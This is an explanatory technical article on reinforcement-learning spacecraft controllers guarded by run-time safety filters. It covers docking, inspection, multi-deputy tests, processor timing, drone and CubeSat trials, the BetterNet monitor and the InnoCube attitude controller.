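For a cumulative fuel limit, $h$ is the delta-v left in the budget. Every use of the thrusters permanently lowers it. An optimizing filter enforcing this limit would reduce all thrust toward zero as the budget ran out, leaving the deputy unable to brake to avoid a collision.

Dunlap and colleagues used a switching filter instead. It repeatedly predicts how much fuel the deputy would have used by the time a backup controller had brought it to the nearest fuel-free ellipse. When the predicted total reaches the limit, the backup takes over and stays in control. It steers toward the velocities that this ellipse requires:

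$$\dot x=\tfrac{n}{2}\,y,\qquad \dot y=-2n\,x$$

where $x$ is the deputy's height above the chief and $y$ its distance ahead. In a 7,000-second simulation, a controller designed to waste fuel ran until the filter took over, and the deputy reached its ellipse within the budget. The ellipse keeps the deputy clear of the chief but does not guarantee every other limit. A parked deputy could still drift through the Sun-avoidance cone, for example.

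### Inspection with full control of orientation

In the 2024 study, the network controls three thrusts and three torques. The thrusters are fixed to the body, so turning the spacecraft also turns the direction of thrust. The chief has 100 points weighted by priority, and the deputy succeeds when it has seen points that make up 95% of the total weight. The simulator tracks temperature and battery charge. The filter enforces nine of the eleven kinds of limit, leaving out communication and fuel.

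The network still acts every 10 seconds, but the filter checks and corrects the command every second. Ten seconds between checks would be too long, because the barrier inequality limits how fast $h$ may change at a given moment, and 10 seconds of full thrust along one axis changes the speed by 0.83 m/s, most of the 0.97 m/s that this study's looser speed limit allows at 100 meters. The STARS team also developed discrete barrier functions for inspection, which constrain the value of $h$ at the next step instead of its rate of change. A typical condition is $h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so $h$ can shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step and never becomes negative.

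Dunlap and colleagues trained ten agents with the filter and ten without it. At first, agents without the filter crashed, flew away or ran out of power, and saw very few points. The filter prevented these failures, so agents with it saw almost all the points from the start. By the end of training, both groups completed the task in under an hour. Agents with the filter used more delta-v, 15.9 m/s compared with 10.9 m/s, but broke a limit in 0.2% of time steps, compared with 4.7% for agents without it, which mostly broke the speed limit near the chief.

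Most of the remaining violations involved this study's 5 m/s limit on speed along each axis. A separate speed limit near the chief is stricter than 5 m/s within about 620 meters, and these agents almost never broke it. In a few attempts, they must therefore have flown very far from the chief they were supposed to inspect.

The study tested each agent only in the configuration in which it had trained. Agents lost no reward when the filter intervened. In the docking experiments, that setup produced agents that depended on the filter, and the same may have happened here. Nobody added a filter to the agents that had trained without one, so it is also unclear how much of the extra fuel went into obeying the limits and how much into habits learned with the filter on. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues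 flew inspection controllers on drones, and the team later tested Sun avoidance in orbit.

### Several deputies

Several deputies can share the work, but each is also an obstacle to the others. One STARS group trained three inspectors to fly between 20 fixed viewpoints. When two viewpoints were less than 250 meters apart and another inspector was likely to cross the path, a collision was almost certain.

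If a network receives a separate set of numbers for every other deputy, engineers have to train a new network whenever the number of deputies changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024) avoided this by dividing the space around each deputy into 8 or 100 regions. For each region, the network receives either the distance to the nearest deputy or the number of deputies in that region. The input stays the same size however many deputies there are, and every deputy runs a copy of the same network.

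The team trained with three deputies and tested with one to five. With three or more, every version had a success score of 100%, meaning at least 75% of all attempts succeeded. Even networks that received no information about other deputies did this well, so the information mainly helped save fuel. Networks that received distances in 100 regions used the least fuel, and their total stayed about the same from two deputies to five, while the total for most other networks kept rising. In one example with three deputies, each used less than 2 m/s of delta-v. A single deputy was less reliable. The best score, from agents that had trained alone, was about 90%, or roughly 70% of all attempts.

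The filter is responsible for keeping the deputies apart, and it receives the exact position and velocity of every deputy regardless of what the networks observe. Each network's input therefore stays the same size as deputies join, but the filter has more pairs to keep apart, rising from one pair with two deputies to ten with five. The study measured success, reward, fuel, torque and duration, but not how often the deputies broke a limit.

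The 2023 study of the limits compared two ways of organizing such a filter. A centralized filter corrects the commands of all deputies in one calculation, which requires constant communication. With decentralized filters, each deputy operates independently and corrects its own command, using the positions and motion of the others but no information about what they will do next.

Dunlap and colleagues ran both designs from the same 2,000 random starting situations, with five deputies and 500 seconds per run. The centralized filter kept every limit in all runs, and the decentralized filters kept every limit in 90.95% of them. All the failures involved a rule that a deputy must not end up facing the Sun if it turns its camera toward another deputy. Each decentralized filter assumed that its deputy could accelerate fully to obey this rule. When a second limit needed some of the same thrust, the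 deputy could not accelerate fully, and the other filters did not compensate. Without the rule, the decentralized filters succeeded in every run. No main controller was pushing the deputies toward danger in these runs. The team tested each design against an aggressive controller in only one simulation, and both kept all the limits.

### Safety without a probability

In October 2026, Carer and Abdin, two researchers at CentraleSupélec in France, objected to this approach in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the filters certify safety only for an assumed model of the spacecraft and do not let a mission designer choose an acceptable probability of a violation. Real spacecraft have errors in their position estimates, and their thrusters do not deliver exactly the commanded thrust. A check of the planned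 path alone can only return a pass or a fail, not the probability that these errors will cause a violation. In one of their examples, the planned path passes at the edge of a 30-meter keep-out zone, and with realistic errors the spacecraft enters the zone 62% of the time.

In Carer and Abdin's own method, the designer sets a maximum share of maneuvers that may enter the zone. A network learns to choose the next viewpoint from a set of 100, and training raises the penalty for violations until their rate falls below the maximum. The simulations include position errors of about half a meter and thrust errors of about 2%. With the maximum set at 2%, 0.47% of the network's maneuvers entered the zone, and the inspection covered 98.7% of the surface visible from the viewpoints. A simple planner with a fixed 5-meter safety margin had a violation rate of 1.14% but used less fuel. Carer and Abdin tested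 the planner with only that one margin.

The objection is correct about the inspection filters described so far. Designers cannot set a failure rate for them in advance, though they can estimate it afterward by simulation. Even after 2,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15%.

But a chosen probability also depends on a model, and Carer and Abdin's model uses the same Clohessy-Wiltshire equations and assumes normally distributed errors. With about 25 maneuvers per inspection, a violation rate of 0.47% per maneuver means roughly one violation in every nine inspections, although entering the zone does not necessarily mean a collision.

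The STARS team's best method for handling unmodeled disturbances is disturbance-robust backup control barrier functions, which guarantee safety against every such disturbance up to a chosen size. This guarantee requires a stricter separation limit. If unknown forces could weaken the deputy's braking by up to 0.01 m/s², designers would use a braking acceleration of 0.068 m/s² instead of 0.078 in the formula, and the permitted closing speed at 100 meters would fall from 3.7 to 3.5 m/s.

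The probability that a disturbance causes a violation is at most the probability that one exceeds the chosen size during the mission. Designers need flight data to estimate this limit. If they choose a very large size as a precaution, the deputy may be too restricted to do its job. Errors in the measured position are a separate problem, which the team's inspection simulations avoid by giving the filter the exact state.

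## Tests on processors, drones and a satellite in orbit

A controller that works in simulation still has to run on a slow flight computer and cope with imperfect measurements, and operators have to be willing to use it. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues proposed two nine-level scales to track progress toward meeting these requirements. They wrote the scales with a working group from the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office. The readiness scale rates how mature the technology is, and the trust scale is based on who finds its behavior acceptable and understandable. The table gives levels 3 to 9 for their example, a hypothetical network that docks a spacecraft.

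| Level | Readiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The simulation includes turning, and the team compares prototype safety filters | A tester accepts the network in simulation |
| 4 | A more detailed simulation includes contact forces | A tester accepts it under varied conditions |
| 5 | It runs on stand-ins such as drones and on flight-like processors, and operators use a prototype interface | An operator accepts it on the stand-ins |
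| 6 | It runs in real time on the actual spacecraft hardware | An operator accepts it on that hardware |
| 7 | A satellite in orbit practices with a simulated partner | An operator accepts it for planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | Two real spacecraft dock, with permission before each phase | An operator accepts it for a wide variety of tasks |
| 9 | It has succeeded in several mission programs | Operators in general accept and request it |

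The simulated docking and inspection experiments fit roughly at level 3. The two scales can also diverge, as when operators are overconfident in an immature system or leave a useful, mature one unused because they don't trust it.

### Computing time on four processors

In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed inspection networks and optimizing filters on four processors. Three were commercial NVIDIA Jetson boards (AGX Orin, Orin Nano and AGX Xavier), which have no special protection against radiation and suit short missions in low orbit. The fourth, the Unibap iX10, tolerates some radiation. The team ran each configuration on at least 1,000 different spacecraft states and measured the time from input to output. The table gives the results in milliseconds, where "typical" means the average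 of the middle half of the measurements.

| Calculation | iX10, typical | iX10, longest | Jetson boards, typical | Jetson boards, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.02–0.03 | 0.16 | 0.8–1.3 | 5.3 |
| Explicit filter | 0.12 | 0.42 | 2.8–6.9 | 148 |
| Implicit filter, 10-second steps | 0.5 | 0.81 | 5.6–35 | 543 |
| Implicit filter, 1-second steps | 5.4–5.6 | 9.2 | 12–22 | 64 |
| Discrete filter | 3.9–15 | 60,000 | 14–36 | 579 |

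On the iX10, the network, the explicit filter and the faster implicit filter all took less than 2 milliseconds, even when a network and a filter ran together. In the STARS overview, Hobbs and colleagues also give the 2-millisecond figure for the commercial boards and for most filter configurations. The 2024 measurements do not support this, since every filter typically took longer on the Jetson boards. Software may explain much of the difference in speed, because the team used Python and a robotics messaging system on the Jetson boards but C++ and simple scripts on the iX10.

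Whether the controller can keep up with the spacecraft matters more than the 2-millisecond figure. Dunlap and colleagues estimate that inspection needs at most ten commands per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. On one board, the explicit filter's slowest run exceeded that limit at 148 milliseconds, though a typical run took about 4. The implicit filter's 543 milliseconds comes from a set of runs whose times closely resemble the discrete filter's on the same board, so the data may have been mixed up. In the simulated inspections, the filter checked commands only once per second, so even these delays would have fit.

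The discrete filter has to solve a harder, nonlinear problem. On the iX10, the solver sometimes ran until the team's 60-second cutoff when the filter was used with a network that received only position and velocity. With a network that received all eleven inputs, it never took longer than 62 milliseconds. Because the solver's speed depends on the network, engineers who retrain a network may have to repeat the timing tests for such a filter, even though they do not have to verify its logic again.

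The team left testing on radiation-hardened processors, the slowest kind, for future work. The tests also timed single calculations without simulating where the commands would take the spacecraft.

### Drones in place of spacecraft

At AFRL's Local Intelligent Network of Collaborative Satellites (LINCS) laboratory, four-rotor drones fly inside a cage and imitate spacecraft motion. A computer simulates the orbits, including the effect of the Earth's equatorial bulge, which the training simulator leaves out. The computer then shrinks the path to fit the room. In the inspection trials, the team divided distances by 65 to 300 and times by 10 to 20. With the smallest factors, a 100-meter flight becomes about 1.5 meters and an hour becomes six minutes. Cameras track the drones, and a separate laboratory filter keeps them from hitting the walls or each other.

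For these trials, Dunlap and colleagues trained 20 networks, ten with only position and velocity as inputs and ten with all eleven inputs. From each group, they chose a baseline network and the one with the highest reward. In simulation, the four had success rates of 40% to 93%. None received further training before the flights.

In six open-loop runs, the network and the filter received only the simulated state, and the drone copied the resulting path. Such runs show a maneuver but do not test how the controller handles bad measurements. In one run, a network had inspected almost every point on the chief after 350 seconds, using less than 5 m/s of delta-v, but then kept circling and burning fuel to inspect the last few. With the filter on, the same network missed some points and used 10 m/s less delta-v.

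In another open-loop run, a conventional controller steered toward the chief by design. The filter held the simulated deputy 10 meters away, as intended. The drone did not follow the path perfectly and strayed inside the limit. The filter could not react because it did not receive the drone's real position.

The team then repeated three of the runs in closed loop, feeding the drone's measured position and velocity back to the controller. This time the simulated deputy also crossed the 10-meter limit, even though the filter was on. It then hovered around the limit instead of continuing toward the chief. Once $h$ is negative, the control barrier inequality requires it to rise, so the filter pushes the deputy back out.

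In the other two closed-loop runs, the network responded to the noise by constantly changing thrust. The deputy drifted off its expected path toward a wall, and the laboratory filter had to intervene whether or not the spacecraft filter was on. Dunlap and colleagues concluded that the system was robust to disturbances and that the filter needed minor improvements. The networks kept circling the chief, but the filter failed to enforce the one limit that its dedicated test was meant to check.

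The noise was severe, however. The trials divided distances by 65 and times by 10, so an error of 1 centimeter in the room represented 65 centimeters in space, and an error of 1 cm/s represented 6.5 cm/s, almost a third of the speed permitted at 10 meters from the chief. Filters with a margin for disturbances, like those the STARS team developed, might have kept speeds within the limit, but these trials did not include them.

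De la Barcena, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) worked with Hobbs on a version of the drone tests for university laboratories that uses much cheaper, 27-gram drones. In *Testing Spacecraft Formation Flying with Crazyflie Drones as Satellite Surrogates*, they shrank distances by a factor of 4,000 and had the drones follow coasting ellipses and a path generated by a docking network. The drones were themselves simulated, so the study tested the method without real-world noise.

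### A joystick test and the operator's screen

Researchers also tested a pointing filter at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on a platform that can turn and move like a spacecraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a person steered the platform with a joystick while a green laser showed where its sensor was pointing. The filter kept the laser out of a forbidden zone marked by a ring. The test involved no neural network, so it supports the claim that the same kind of filter can guard any controller, including a human.

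The STARS team also connected its operator interface to the LINCS laboratory. When an operator chose another network or adjusted the safety limits, the controller changed immediately. A mock-up timeline showed when the filter had intervened and which limit had triggered it.

The team wanted the interface to help operators understand what the spacecraft was doing and trust it only as far as its performance justified, but left testing whether it did so to a later study. The drone trials cover much of readiness level 5, but reaching the same level of trust requires an operator's judgment.

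### From thousands of simulations to one satellite

In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues published the results of a test on a satellite in orbit. They describe the satellite only as a 6U CubeSat, a standard size about as large as a shoebox, and do not give the date of the test. The network had to keep a sensor pointed in a set direction in Hill's frame while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It chose a series of target orientations, called waypoints, rather than controlling the reaction wheels directly. The satellite's existing control system then turned the satellite toward each waypoint.

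Santos, Binz and colleagues, including Hobbs, had described the network in a 2026 conference paper on waypoint generation. They trained it on a simple model of the satellite's motion. Behrendt, Mangel, Hobbs and Moeller described the stress testing in a second 2026 paper. They used combinatorial testing, which tries many combinations of conditions, and adaptive stress testing, which searches for conditions that make the controller fail. After thousands of runs with the simple model, the team moved to a more detailed simulation of the satellite.

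Ten processor-in-the-loop tests followed. A simulator sent the satellite's state to the flight processor as ordinary telemetry, the network on the processor chose a waypoint, and the simulator calculated how the satellite would respond. In eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, the commands also passed through a copy of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove real reaction wheels.

The processor tests showed that the network was sending new waypoints too often, before the satellite had settled from the previous turn, and that the waypoint commands were being calculated incorrectly. The team fixed both problems before the flight. Measuring only computing time, without connecting a simulator, would probably have missed them. The team did not inject faults such as a broken sensor, and it skipped tests on drones and robotic arms because the network did not use a camera.

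In orbit, the network held the sensor close to the set direction until the Sun approached, then turned it away and kept the 45-degree separation. After the flight, the team reran the test in the simple simulation and in both laboratory setups, starting each run from the satellite's actual initial state. The orientations usually agreed with the flight data to within 5 degrees. The differences were largest while the satellite was settling after a big turn.

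Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behavior in orbit, but their comparison supports only the narrower claim that the simulators reproduce the satellite's motion well once the starting state is known. Nobody knows that state precisely days or weeks ahead, so, as the team acknowledges, tests before a flight are mainly useful for showing trends and the likely range of performance.

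The paper leaves analysis of the safety filter to future work, so it does not report how often the filter changed a command or whether the network would have avoided the Sun without it. This filter acts on waypoints, while the optimizing filters in the docking and inspection experiments adjust thrust or torque. According to Hobbs and colleagues, designers filtering waypoints can either switch to a backup or use a command reference governor, which modifies the target given to the next controller. Both methods tend to intervene more than necessary, and neither can directly enforce every limit on speed or torque.

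The test also involved only the satellite's orientation. A pointing mistake can reduce the satellite's power or interrupt contact with the ground, but a mistake near another spacecraft can destroy both spacecraft. In the docking example, readiness level 7 requires a satellite in orbit to practice its approach with a simulated partner. The CubeSat test took place in orbit but did not include an approach.

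### A warning almost six minutes ahead

The same paper describes BetterNet, a monitor that predicts when a network is about to perform badly. Before the flight, engineers use simulation data to fit a statistical model that links activity inside the network to its performance. During a mission, the model can estimate the probability that the network will meet its requirements. It also calculates an outlier score, which rises when the situation is unlike the simulations used to build the model.

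The team applied BetterNet to data from the CubeSat flight. The satellite had to point within 30 degrees of the set direction and stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The outlier score stayed low throughout, which meant that the simulations had covered this kind of situation.

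The network may have been right to miss the pointing requirement. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the set direction, no orientation can satisfy both requirements, and the spacecraft should turn away from the Sun. The Sun's motion is predictable, so an ordinary calculation could have given a similar warning. A failure without such an obvious cause would be a harder test. The paper reports only this case and gives no rate of false alarms.

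A monitor like this could complement a safety filter, which cannot make a network finish its task. The monitor could detect when the network is performing poorly and switch to a simpler controller that can finish the task.

### Würzburg's network controlled the wheels directly

Researchers at the University of Würzburg had already flown a learned attitude controller on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe the flight as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. On October 30, 2025, their network turned the satellite to within 1 degree of its target orientation on every axis in 114 seconds.

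This network commanded the torque of the reaction wheels once per second, with no conventional controller in between. This is lower-level control than choosing waypoints, and problems with the wheels affect it more directly. But the task was simpler because the network did not have to balance pointing against avoiding the Sun.

Unlike in the simulation, each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and at low speeds the wheels sometimes ignored commands or gave false speed readings. The network had never trained with these faults, but it had trained with varied satellite properties and sensor noise. When a wheel stopped responding, the network could not hold the target precisely until the wheel recovered. On December 17, a version with further training completed seven turns in a 15-minute experiment, each time reaching an error below 1 degree. These errors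 are relative to gyroscope readings, since the satellite had no accurate way to measure its absolute orientation.

InnoCube's 40-megahertz microcontroller took about 38 milliseconds to calculate a command, using a network with three hidden layers of 64 nodes. This was fast enough for one command per second. The chip was far slower than any in the AFRL timing tests, but it did not have to run an optimizing filter.

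To protect the satellite, Djebko and colleagues capped the speed and torque of the wheels and ran a "safety cage" alongside the network. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or broke another limit, the cage switched the network off and left the satellite idle until an operator reset it. The STARS filters were meant to avoid this kind of interruption. It was acceptable on InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on all its long sides and can charge its battery even while tumbling.
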